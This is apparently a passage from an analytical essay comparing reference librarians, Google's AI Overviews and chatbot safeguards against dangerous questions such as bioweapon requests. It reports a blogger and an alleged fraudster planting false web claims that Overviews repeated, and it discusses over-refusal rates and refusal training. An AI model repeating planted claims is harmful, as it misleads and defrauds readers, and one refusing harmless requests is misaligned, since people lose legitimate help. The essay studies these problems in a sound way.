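| Maryland, 1983 | 2,400 in public libraries | 55% | 6% | 39% |
| Paskoff | Six factual questions to each of 51 health libraries | 63% | 4% | 33% |
| Agosto and Anderton | 125 easy ones by telephone | 94% | 6% | 1% |

The share of correct answers varied widely, but in three of the four tests only about one answer in twenty was wrong. Hernon and McClure's test was the exception, perhaps because government documents are hard to search. The researchers did not all define a wrong answer the same way, so small differences between the tests mean little. In the Maryland and health library tests, librarians who did not find the answer usually gave part of it, suggested where to look or said they could not answer. The health librarians referred a quarter of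 the questions to someone else.

### Asking for something dangerous

As a library school student, Robert Hauptman ran the best-known test of whether librarians would refuse a question. He published the experiment in 1976, and *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach* (Rootes, 2003) describes it. Hauptman went to six public and seven academic libraries, made sure each time that he was talking to the reference librarian, and asked for help with explosives. He tried to seem like a person of questionable character.

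Holt (2003) writes in *PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts* that librarians in the first experiment gave the researcher "relatively unquestioning (if sometimes ineffective) assistance". Robert Dowd repeated the experiment in 1989 with a request about an illegal drug. Ball and Oppenheim report that responses varied but no librarian flatly refused.

Hauptman concluded that a librarian's responsibility for the safety of the community outweighs the reader's right to seek information. Dowd concluded the opposite, that librarians owed such a reader a proper answer. Hauptman's article started a long argument in a profession that had written little about its ethics. He recalled in *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information* (1991) that there had been "virtually nothing available in the literature" before his article.

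The profession's official principles are much closer to Dowd's view. In its Library Bill of Rights, adopted in 1939 and revised several times since, the American Library Association tells libraries to offer all points of view and not to exclude material because of "partisan or doctrinal disapproval". The association's code of ethics, which *Democracy and Homeland Security* summarises, commits librarians to intellectual freedom and to protecting readers' privacy, and asks them to keep their personal convictions separate from their duties. Holt counted 49 states that also gave library users some legal protection of their confidentiality.

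Bunge thinks Hauptman misdescribed the problem as a clash between professional rules and personal conscience. Bunge argues that a librarian has special duties to the reader and ordinary duties to everyone else, including a duty not to help anyone injure them. She should therefore ask how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, and what would happen if readers could no longer trust librarians. Bunge quotes John Swan, another participant in the debate, as saying that "Reading about bomb building is not the same as bombing". Bunge thinks a librarian is justified in refusing if she has reasonably clear knowledge that the reader means to hurt someone, but not if she has only a vague suspicion.

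The rule is sensible, but librarians could rarely use it to refuse a request. They help strangers with any subject, for a few minutes at a time, and people planning a crime seldom say so. Librarians also get little practice with such decisions. *Ethical Issues in Reference* mentions a survey in which only about 40% of respondents had faced an ethical dilemma at work.

Ball and Oppenheim asked whether a librarian could withhold a book on fighting techniques from a violent-looking person who hinted at using them on someone, and 76% of the librarians said no and 12% said yes. Library students were a little more willing to withhold it. People don't always behave as they say they would, and some of the librarians who said no might well hesitate if they faced such a person.

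Holt gives a practical reason for not acting on suspicion. A woman in Raleigh, North Carolina, used a shared computer at her apartment complex to read a newspaper article headlined "Bomb School", about training at a military base. Some days later the police came to ask her about it. Librarians who judged readers by their questions or their appearance would make the same mistake, and people might stop asking. The librarians who helped Hauptman were right to trust him, since he was only doing research, but we can't tell from one harmless visitor how they would have treated the rare dangerous one.

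Refusals would not have achieved much anyway, because anyone turned away by one of Hauptman's libraries could have tried the other twelve. Librarians keep readers' questions confidential, so the first would not normally have warned the next. Withholding a document works better before it reaches the library, as with the classified weapons reports that were meant to stay off the open shelves at Los Alamos.

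In 2014 Philip Barnett proposed a middle course in *The Reference Librarian*. A librarian asked about explosives or dangerous drugs could provide the material along with facts about the dangers, including real examples of what has gone wrong. Barnett hoped this might deter people from searching alone, with nobody to warn them. The idea seems most useful for a curious teenager who hasn't thought about the risk of injury. It would do little to stop someone who wants to hurt other people, because that person is looking for something dangerous.

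### Avoiding controversial books

Librarians seldom refused a question at the desk, but many were much more cautious when they ordered books. Fiske's team held 204 interviews in 26 Californian communities between 1956 and 1958, when the hunt for communists had made librarians nervous. Nearly half of those interviewed firmly supported the freedom to read. Yet nearly two-thirds of the librarians who helped to choose books remembered rejecting a book because it or its author was controversial, and nearly a fifth habitually avoided such books.

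Libraries kept some of their books off the open shelves. *In the Library with the Lead Pipe* reports that 82% of the lending libraries in Fiske's study restricted some items, for example by keeping them in the librarian's office or under the front desk. Nearly a third had permanently removed controversial items. The librarians said that a book had to be "suitable" or in "good taste", and didn't call this censorship.

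Latham (2014), in *Heat, Humility, and Hubris*, complains that later writers reduced 1,500 pages of interview notes to two numbers and rarely asked what those numbers measured. Nobody taped the interviews, and when an interviewee objected to note-taking, the interviewer wrote the answers afterwards from memory. The two-thirds figure is easy to misread because it counts a librarian who had once passed over a single novel the same as one who did so every month. The one-fifth of librarians who habitually avoided controversy are better evidence of over-blocking.

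Recent studies have mostly looked at American schools, and their results vary widely. In a 2016 survey by School Library Journal, more than nine in ten elementary and middle school librarians had recently decided against buying a book because it might cause controversy. Tudor and colleagues cite another survey, of 1,069 school librarians, in which 4.8% reported censoring themselves. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, since people are more willing to say they skipped a book than to call themselves censors.

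Library catalogues avoid this problem. In 2002 Ken Coley searched the catalogues of 100 Texas high schools for 20 well-reviewed but controversial books. He assumed that a library with fewer than half of them was censoring itself, and 82% had fewer than half. But a small school may not have had the money for them. Tudor and colleagues repeated the study with 55 books and 90 schools, and compared each school with others of similar size. More than half of the libraries had at least as many of the books as expected for their school's size. Libraries were less likely to have books with transgender or other LGBTQ content, and most likely to have books with swearing, drinking or drugs.

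This comparison is fairer to small schools, but it can miss a cause that schools share. If every librarian in Texas avoids the same book, the expected number falls for every school, and no single school looks unusual.

Outside pressure has increased since then. In a survey of 729 school librarians, reported in School Library Journal's *Book Challenges Are Having a Chilling Effect on School Librarians Nationwide* (2023), 37% said complaints about books had influenced their purchases, up from 27% a year earlier. The survey also found that 47% had removed books without being told to, though some of those books were merely out of date. Education Week (2023) reports that 53% of school library staff in another survey were less likely to choose potentially controversial titles because of the disputes. *It's Banned Books Week. For librarians that means soft censorship* (Gellman, 2026) describes an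 increase in Connecticut in quiet restrictions on books that had drawn complaints or informal challenges.

*Who Decides What Books are in Your Child's School Library?* (Spears, 2026) cites American Library Association figures showing that people challenged 4,235 titles in 2025, compared with an average of 273 a year between 2001 and 2020. Pressure groups, officials, boards and administrators started nearly 92% of these challenges. A Texas librarian told School Library Journal that her district had asked staff to look closely at any books listed on one ratings website. When many schools check their shelves against the same list, they all lose the same books.

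A student may still find the book in a shop or at the public library. A Californian librarian in the same survey objected that some parents monitor their children's library accounts and others have no car.

Fear of complaints seems to have shaped these collections more than the risk of injury. In the 2023 survey, the most common reason for not buying a book was sexual content, but most of the British librarians were willing to stock the harmful diet book. The comparison is loose because they worked in a different country 20 years earlier. Still, the difference would fit the fact that a parent can object to a novel after seeing one page, while a reader would need expert knowledge to object to a heating time.

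### What the reader took away

Reference librarians rarely kept dangerous information from anyone, so any protection they gave came from how they answered. One part of this was referring readers elsewhere, which they did less often than they could have. In Hernon and McClure's study, librarians referred the reader in 17% of exchanges, and 30 other exchanges ended with "don't know" and no suggestion of where to go next.

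A named source lets readers judge an answer, look it up again and find out who is responsible if it is wrong. In the Maryland test, librarians named a source about half the time. Librarians did worse on the telephone, where Agosto and Anderton heard no source in 86 of their 125 calls and a complete reference in only seven. Of the 25 librarians they asked about Valentine's Day, seven went to check the date or ask a colleague before answering, but none of those seven said where the answer came from. Visitors to the desk were better off because the librarian often handed them the book itself, with its author and publisher on the cover.

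A person with a dangerous plan had to get to the library, ask a stranger for help, and read and understand what the stranger found. A librarian who followed Bunge's advice would help with the index but would not explain the chemistry or suggest what to do next. This probably stopped some people who lacked skill or patience. It also hindered honest readers, as did wrong and missing answers, which were as likely to frustrate a home canner as a bomber.

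Human contact is the hardest part to assess. Having to ask face to face may have put off some people with bad intentions, along with teenagers with innocent but embarrassing questions, but nobody has counted them. A librarian could also notice that a reader was upset or in danger. In a Slovenian test that Ball and Oppenheim describe, researchers posing as readers asked public librarians for material on suicide and other disturbing subjects. The librarians were not shocked, and they did not seem to realise that the requests raised any ethical question. A reader who asks about suicide may need help more than a book, and these librarians had the chance to offer it.

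## Google's AI Overviews: one answer above the links

Reference librarians usually answered a question by finding a source and handing it over. Google's search engine long did something similar, giving readers a ranked list of links to choose from. In May 2024, Google began showing US users an AI-written answer above the links (Toniolo, 2026, *Affidarsi ai risultati dell’IA per le ricerche su Google*). Google calls this answer an AI Overview.

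By July 2025 more than 2 billion people were seeing Overviews, according to a Google figure cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Most of them had not asked for one. People have to open a chatbot to use it, but an Overview appears automatically on the results page, and some readers may not realise that an AI wrote it.

### How Google makes an Overview

Google explains the process only in outline. For someone who wants to know how long to heat jars of green beans, it goes roughly like this:

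1. The person types a question into the search box.
2. Google's systems decide whether to show an Overview. Google says they do so when a summary would add something to the ordinary results and they have high confidence in its quality. They hold back on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing topics, but Google does not publish the criteria.
3. The search engine finds relevant web pages, and can also draw on Google's own database of facts.
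4. A version of Gemini, Google's AI model, writes a new text based on this material.
5. Google attaches links to parts of the text and puts it at the top of the page.

Google was already a gatekeeper before 2024, because few people look far down a list of results. The fourth step is the larger change. Someone who opened a page about canning read what its author had written, under the name of a university, a jar manufacturer or a hobbyist. An Overview blends several pages into one text. If one page gives the right processing time for small jars and another gives the right time for large ones, the Overview could make a dangerous mistake that neither author made by giving the shorter time for large jars.

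Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 to see when Overviews appear. They found Overviews on 13.7% of the searches, but half of the searches were about sport, so this average is a poor guide to everyday use. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 84.3% of those beginning with "how". People who type a full question, as they might ask a librarian, are therefore the most likely to get a written answer. Google was more cautious about politics, where 7.5% of searches produced an Overview, than about health, where 26.6% did.

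In the same study, the typical Overview had eight links, and the linked sites were rated higher on average than those in the ordinary first-page results. The averages were 0.73 and 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on ratings of news sites by experts and members of the public. However, only 60% of the Overview links led to a site with a rating, and many of the rest led to social media or company websites. Nearly 30% of the linked sites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results.

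### How often people open the sources

The links in an AI Overview protect readers only if they open them, and they rarely do. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recorded the web browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*, found that people clicked a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

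These figures have some weaknesses. The researchers reloaded the results pages in April, by which time some would have changed, and they counted clicks on only the first three cited sources. The questions that trigger an Overview may also differ from those that don't. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the search's wording and each person's habits, but they did not claim that Overviews caused it.

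Xu and colleagues describe a randomised experiment that gives better evidence of cause. Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and led to a third more searches ending without a click. Users did not report being more satisfied.

A click rate of 1% sounds worse than it is. Someone who wants the length of a film has little reason to check the answer, and even without an Overview, people in the Pew study left 85% of results pages without opening any of the results. But a home canner with the same habit will not check a heating time either, and will use whatever time the summary gave, even if its sources are sound and its links work.

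The list of links under an Overview does sometimes help readers catch an error. Late in 2025 a Toronto data analyst, Stephen Punwasi, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The Overview's answer was that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. Directly below it was a newspaper headline about the mystery surrounding the death. The New York Times reported this in an article that the Miami Herald also ran, as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Punwasi noticed the contradiction without opening a link because the headline happened to address his question, but few headlines would expose an error such as a wrong heating time.

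### The test for the New York Times

The article, published in April 2026, reported a test that Oumi, an AI start-up, ran at the newspaper's request. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. A program typed each question into Google and saved the Overview and the passages it linked to. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the hardest questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

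The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But Oumi also checked how many of the correct ones were grounded answers, meaning that their linked sources fully supported what they said. The share of correct answers that failed this test rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives the outcome for all answers:

| Outcome | Gemini 2, October 2025 | Gemini 3, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
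| Correct and fully supported by the links | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Incorrect | 15% | 9% |

Fewer answers were wrong in February, but the linked pages confirmed the whole answer less often. Because hardly anyone opens the links, the newer version probably misled fewer people overall, although readers who did open them were often worse off.

Some of the failures began with poor sources. An Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year is 1986. Of its three links, one led to a Facebook post that did not mention the date, one to a vague travel blog, and one to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In other cases Google found the right page and Gemini still gave a wrong answer. One Overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked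 to the Hall's website, which lists him as a member.

Oumi marked an answer "correct" if it got the requested fact right, even if other statements in it were wrong. An Overview with the right heating time and bad advice about storing the jars would count as correct. An answer was "fully supported" only if the links backed every sentence, so one unsupported remark could disqualify an otherwise sound answer. The links supported 67% of the individual claims in the Overviews.

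### Google's objections

Google's spokesman, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". Google argued that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions do not resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. If so, errors in the answer key cannot explain much of the result.

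The objection that the test was unrealistic is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the questions are harder than most. Oumi also repeated a search several times if no Overview appeared at first. It may therefore have counted errors against Google in answers that Google's systems would usually have withheld.

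Another complaint is that AI programs did the marking. An OpenAI model judged whether answers were correct, and Oumi's own model judged whether the links supported them. People checked samples of these verdicts, but the sample Oumi describes for its own model had only 25 Overviews. Oumi also sells the technology behind that model, so it had a commercial interest in a striking result.

Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is the study's most quoted number and its weakest. It seems to come from applying the error rate to all of Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year, as if every search produced an Overview. In the Pew study 18% did, which would reduce the total to about 9 million an hour, or fewer if everyday questions are easier than SimpleQA's. Even a few million wrong answers an hour would be far more than any publisher could print, though most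 would concern minor facts, such as museum openings.

### A later measurement

The searches Xu and colleagues ran in spring 2026 avoid some of these problems because the questions came from real trends. They split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the linked pages. Oumi had checked only the passages the links pointed to, so it could mark a claim as unsupported when the evidence was elsewhere on the page.

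The pages supported 89% of the claims. Most of the other 11% did not appear on any page the researchers could read. The sources contradicted 2.7% of all claims and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Again, an AI model did the checking, but two people re-examined 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98. The researchers excluded links to social media, which may have supported some of the missing claims.

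The 11% error rate can't be compared directly with Oumi's 56% because it counts individual claims, while Oumi's counts whole answers. The Overviews in this study contained about 13 claims each. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, only about 22% of the Overviews (0.89^13) would have every claim supported. Unsupported claims probably cluster in bad answers, so the true share should be higher. Still, most answers could contain an unsupported claim even though most claims are supported.

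Xu and colleagues also found that Overviews with more credible sources were not much more faithful to those sources. An Overview could draw on a reliable canning guide and still give the wrong processing time.

### When someone writes the source on purpose

Neither study tested whether the linked pages were true, and people have learned to get false claims into Google's answers by publishing them online. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, wrote a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a South Dakota championship he had invented. A day later, Google's answer named him the leader and mentioned his fictitious victory. Google told the New York Times that most such examples come from searches nobody would really make, and that its spam protections also apply to Overviews.

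Criminals can also use this method for fraud. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used manipulated Overviews to pass himself off as a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. If the allegation is true, a victim who followed the common advice to check a stranger's story against an outside source would have found information he had supplied himself.

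An ordinary list of search results would have shown a claim like Germain's under the name of his own website, a useful warning to readers. An Overview repeats the claim in Google's usual tone and reduces the website's name to a link.

### News questions put to four assistants

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a study led by the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or old news presented as current, appeared in 20%.

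Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each of the four gave a quarter of the answers. The study tested chatbots, so the Gemini result is not a direct measure of Overviews, even though Google builds both on models called Gemini.

The study used journalists as expert judges rather than having one AI mark another. But their employers compete with these assistants for an audience and were pressing regulators to act against them, which may have made the journalists strict on borderline answers. The BBC had found somewhat more errors in a smaller test earlier that year. Newer models have been released since October 2025, so the percentages describe earlier versions of the products.

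### Why a librarian's score means something else

Google's 91% cannot be fairly compared with the 55% that researchers once gave reference librarians, mainly because the questions were different. Hernon and McClure chose questions that government documents could answer, while OpenAI chose questions that an AI model had answered incorrectly. Librarians' own scores varied with the questions, from 94% on easy ones by telephone to 34% on hard ones about recent news, which is a wider gap than the one between Google's score and any of theirs.

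The tests also treat a missing answer differently. In recounting the Maryland test, Dudak gave librarians credit for sending readers to the right place. Google does something similar when it withholds an Overview and leaves the reader with the links. Oumi could not give credit for that, because it kept searching until it got an Overview or gave up.

The BMJ's reviewers found about a third of the major errors planted in a manuscript. That figure can't be compared directly with Google's 9%, which is a share of answers rather than of errors. The jobs also differ, because a reviewer who misses an error leaves the paper unchanged, while Gemini can add an error when it summarises pages that had none. The EBU's 45% measures something else, since it includes answers with every fact right but a missing or misleading source. Most librarians in the telephone test would also have lost marks for that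 fault.

A fair test would give the same everyday questions to librarians, to people using a plain list of results, and to people who see an Overview. It would count wrong answers separately from missing ones and record what each person ended up believing. The Decoder raises part of this when it asks whether people are better informed with Overviews than without them, a question neither Oumi nor the EBU tried to answer.

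### Correction after a press report

Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit of searches about pregnancy and baby care in which 84% of the results pages had an Overview. The Overviews gave inconsistent information and often left out medical warnings.

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Overviews were giving people misleading health advice. Google then removed some of the summaries, including ones about the normal range for liver blood tests. Amazon had done much the same with AI-written mushroom guides, deleting the books that reporters had asked about.

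Google writes an Overview for each search, and the same question can bring a different answer seconds later. If Google removes the Overview for one question, a similar one may still appear when the question is worded differently. Removing it also doesn't tell people who already read it that it was wrong. When a journal retracts a paper, the notice stays attached to the paper, but a patient who goes back to check a removed Overview will find nothing there.

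An individual can sometimes get a fast correction too. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes an illustrator who drew a picture for a newspaper story about the killing of a three-year-old girl. The story credited the artist in the usual way and contained no error for its editors to catch, but an Overview named the artist as the alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected the Overview.

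### The Munich publishers

On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a German publishing group together with *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps and bills for phone calls that had never happened, and included advice on how readers could protect themselves. The source it linked to was a law firm's warning that concerned a different company and did not mention the publisher.

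The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, where they complained again. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text. Two weeks later Google asked for more information, according to the timeline in PPC Land, a marketing news site. The text changed at some point, and a later Overview warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

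By then the publisher and one of its subsidiaries had gone to court. On 28 May Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. The main question was whose statement an Overview is. Under German law a search engine that lists other people's pages is responsible for their content only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. Google argued that an Overview was just another way of displaying such pages.

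The judges disagreed. The Overview had its own wording and structure, and it made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the system that produced them. German courts had protected search engines because nobody could use the internet without them, but people can find pages without an Overview. American judges had excused Putnam from checking its mushroom encyclopedia, but the Munich judges thought Google could easily compare each summary with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them.

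Google also argued that readers could open the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared these readers to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. An Overview also makes sense by itself, and the judges added that it would be of little use if people had to check every link. The Pew figures support the judges, since readers open the sources in about one in a hundred visits.

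The judges' finding that the Overviews gave no hint of being unreliable is open to question, since the New York Times reports that fine print under each Overview tells people to double-check it. A clearer disclaimer might have made Google's case a little stronger, but it would not have answered the court's other concern, that the publisher had nobody else to sue. The law firm had written a true warning about another company, and only the Overview connected that warning to the publisher.

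### How far the ruling reaches

The order is a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant quickly, before a full trial. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when Connor (2026) reported on it in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

Other German courts have moved in a similar direction. In 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false Overview, though it found that the Overview in that case, about a medical procedure, was not false when read as a whole. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) also lists a Hamburg decision about a claim a chatbot made up and a Hamm decision under competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for such matters, so that case may settle the question before Google's does.

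A Berlin court reached a different result on 1 June 2026. A perfume maker complained that Overviews mentioned its brands while pointing shoppers to cheaper imitations. According to *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SKW Schwarz, these Overviews stayed close to the ordinary search results and linked every statement to one of them. The judges decided that Google was not using the trademarks to sell anything itself. Trademark and defamation law apply different tests, so both rulings can stand. Together they suggest that Google is legally safer when an Overview stays close to its sources than when it adds claims of its own, which would give the company a reason to reverse the trend Oumi found.

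The Munich ruling protects people and companies from false claims about them in an Overview. It does not decide what Google owes a reader who follows an Overview's bad advice. A home canner who got botulism that way would have to bring a different kind of claim, and the publisher's victory would help only to establish that the words were Google's, which is the first step.

### The position in American courts

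Under Section 230, an online service in the United States is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". That description fits an ordinary search result, but it is much less clear that it fits a sentence written by Gemini, especially if no linked page contains it. American courts have not settled the question.

Courts have started to hear defamation cases over the output of Google's AI. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Bard, the Google chatbot that preceded Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this stage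 on ordinary precedents. The decision lets Starbuck try to prove his claims and does not find that Google defamed him. His case is not about Overviews. A Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, has also sued, because Google's AI described a nonexistent lawsuit by the state's attorney general.

In the autumn of 2026, Google did win an American case about Overviews, brought by the education company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske. As Rao (2026) explains in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, the two companies sued under competition law over lost visitors, so the result does not show who is liable for a false statement.

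In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) think the German approach is right. They argue that Google would be liable for mistakes in its summaries if it paid people to write them, and that using a cheaper machine should not change that. They point to Air Canada, which had to honour a discount its chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger. They accept that such liability might make some AI services unprofitable.

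They don't discuss the risk that a company liable for every sentence of an Overview will stop answering whenever someone searches for a business and the word "scam". The US Supreme Court had a similar concern when it protected booksellers in *Smith v. California*, fearing that they would otherwise stock only the books they had inspected. Withholding such answers would have spared the Munich publisher, but it would also have denied the summary to people dealing with the company that the law firm had warned about. They could still have found the warning in the list of links.

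## Dangerous questions put to a chatbot: several safeguards, one company

An AI Overview does harm when it is wrong, but a chatbot can also do harm with a correct answer if the person asking wants to make a biological weapon. Reference librarians almost never refused a dangerous question. Chatbot companies, however, have added several barriers that block such questions automatically, and have published a good deal about how these work in biology.

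### What the companies feared

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says they are meant for models that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in making or using weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable but could not rule it out, so it added the protections as a precaution and kept the option of removing them if later tests were reassuring.

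Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to block sustained help with making such a weapon. Experts told the company that the process is long and has many steps that tend to fail, so a would-be attacker would need help repeatedly. Anthropic does not count it as a failure if someone extracts a single fact that is easy to find elsewhere, though the filters often block such facts too.

OpenAI gave a similar warning a month later. Its executives expected coming models to reach the "high" risk level in the company's safety rules, and Fortune (2025) reported that they worried such models could help people with no scientific background. In a June 2025 statement on biology, OpenAI described its safeguards but withheld details that could help people get around them. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

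### How much a chatbot adds to a web search

These barriers prevent harm only if a chatbot gives an attacker more help than the internet already does. Researchers test this by giving some people the internet alone and others the internet plus an AI model. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) did so with teams of planners in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, and OpenAI made the same kind of comparison in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Anthropic ran its own trial for the Claude Opus 4 system card, the safety document published with the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory.

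| Trial | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Teams planned an attack on paper | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students answered questions on paper | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups wrote a plan over two days | Average score of 25% with the internet alone and 63% with Opus 4 |
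| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance*, 2026 | 153 beginners did laboratory work | 6.6% finished the core tasks with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI |

The two most recent trials seem to disagree because they measured different things. One found that Opus 4 helped people write a better plan, while the laboratory trial tested whether people could carry out the work. Much of laboratory skill comes from practice, and a chatbot can't do the physical steps for them. The laboratory trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. When its researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from modestly less likely to more than twice as likely.

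None of these trials used the models of late 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help an expert with dangerous research, and that the company can no longer give the same assurance about its newest ones. So a beginner with a 2025 chatbot probably posed little added risk. The added risk from a trained biologist with a current one is unknown, and most of the case for strict safeguards now rests on that risk.

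### Removing dangerous texts before training

A model learns from text, so a company can remove hazardous documents before training. Someone who later gets past every other safeguard still won't get the answer, because the model wasn't trained on it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), the best-known test of this idea, trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The filter first ran a quick search for suspicious terms. A classifier, a separate program that sorts texts into harmless and dangerous, then examined the flagged documents more closely.

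The filtered models knew far less about subjects related to biological weapons and did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models that had only received safety training at the end.

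The study also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or a search tool fetched it. This is a serious limit because many chatbots can search the web, and filtering protects them less than it protects a model working from memory. The researchers concluded that developers should combine filtering with other defences. They also tested only small models, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to a large model that can work out some of what it never read.

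Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't screen questions or ban users on someone else's computer, so any protection must be built into the model. For its gpt-oss open-weight models, released in August 2025, OpenAI reused a hazardous-biology filter it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. Anthropic reported the same month, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, that an experimental filter removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of hazardous knowledge.

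Filtering documents out of a model's training data causes no refusals, so a refusal rate can't measure the harm it does. A vaccine researcher may get a vague or mistaken answer and never learn that a missing document was the reason, much as a library reader can't tell which books a cautious librarian decided against buying. The company also can't easily make an exception for that researcher, because the model lacks the knowledge.

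### Training the model to refuse

After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it on examples of good and bad replies, including examples of when to decline. This training is the safeguard most users have encountered. It relies on the plain meaning of a request, so it stops people who ask openly for something harmful, including curious teenagers and anyone who hasn't thought hard about hiding what they want.

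OpenAI has long trained its models to refuse dangerous requests outright. Its 2025 statement describes a more graded approach to questions whose answers could be used in medicine or to make a weapon. The model may explain the subject in general terms but leave out practical instructions. A student who asks how vaccines work still gets a full answer, but a working virologist may not get the part she needs.

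Developers test refusal training with two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported safe replies to more than 98% of the harmful requests and refusals of fewer than one in a thousand harmless ones. These figures cover every kind of harm, and Anthropic chose the requests. A model, like a librarian answering questions by telephone, can do very well on clear cases and much worse on the doubtful ones in between.

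Real misuse provides a less precise test. In a malware case that Anthropic investigated, Claude refused nine out of ten obviously harmful requests, but was less consistent when the purpose was harder to see. Requests with unclear purposes are more common in biology than in most subjects.

Newer models seem to make fewer mistakes with both unsafe and harmless requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most capable broadly released model (OpenAI, 2026), handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Simply making the model more cautious would have improved its handling of unsafe requests but also made it refuse more harmless ones.

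### Classifiers that watch the conversation

The third barrier is outside the model. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves language models, trained to read questions and answers as they appear and to block a narrow range of content. Anthropic built them in three steps:

1. Staff described three kinds of use: prohibited, acceptable but close to the danger, and clearly acceptable. Anthropic calls this description a constitution.
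2. An AI model wrote many example questions and answers of each kind.
3. Anthropic trained the classifiers on the examples, so that they would block the first kind and let the others through.

At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes a two-stage version, in which a fast program picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model identifies the dangerous ones.

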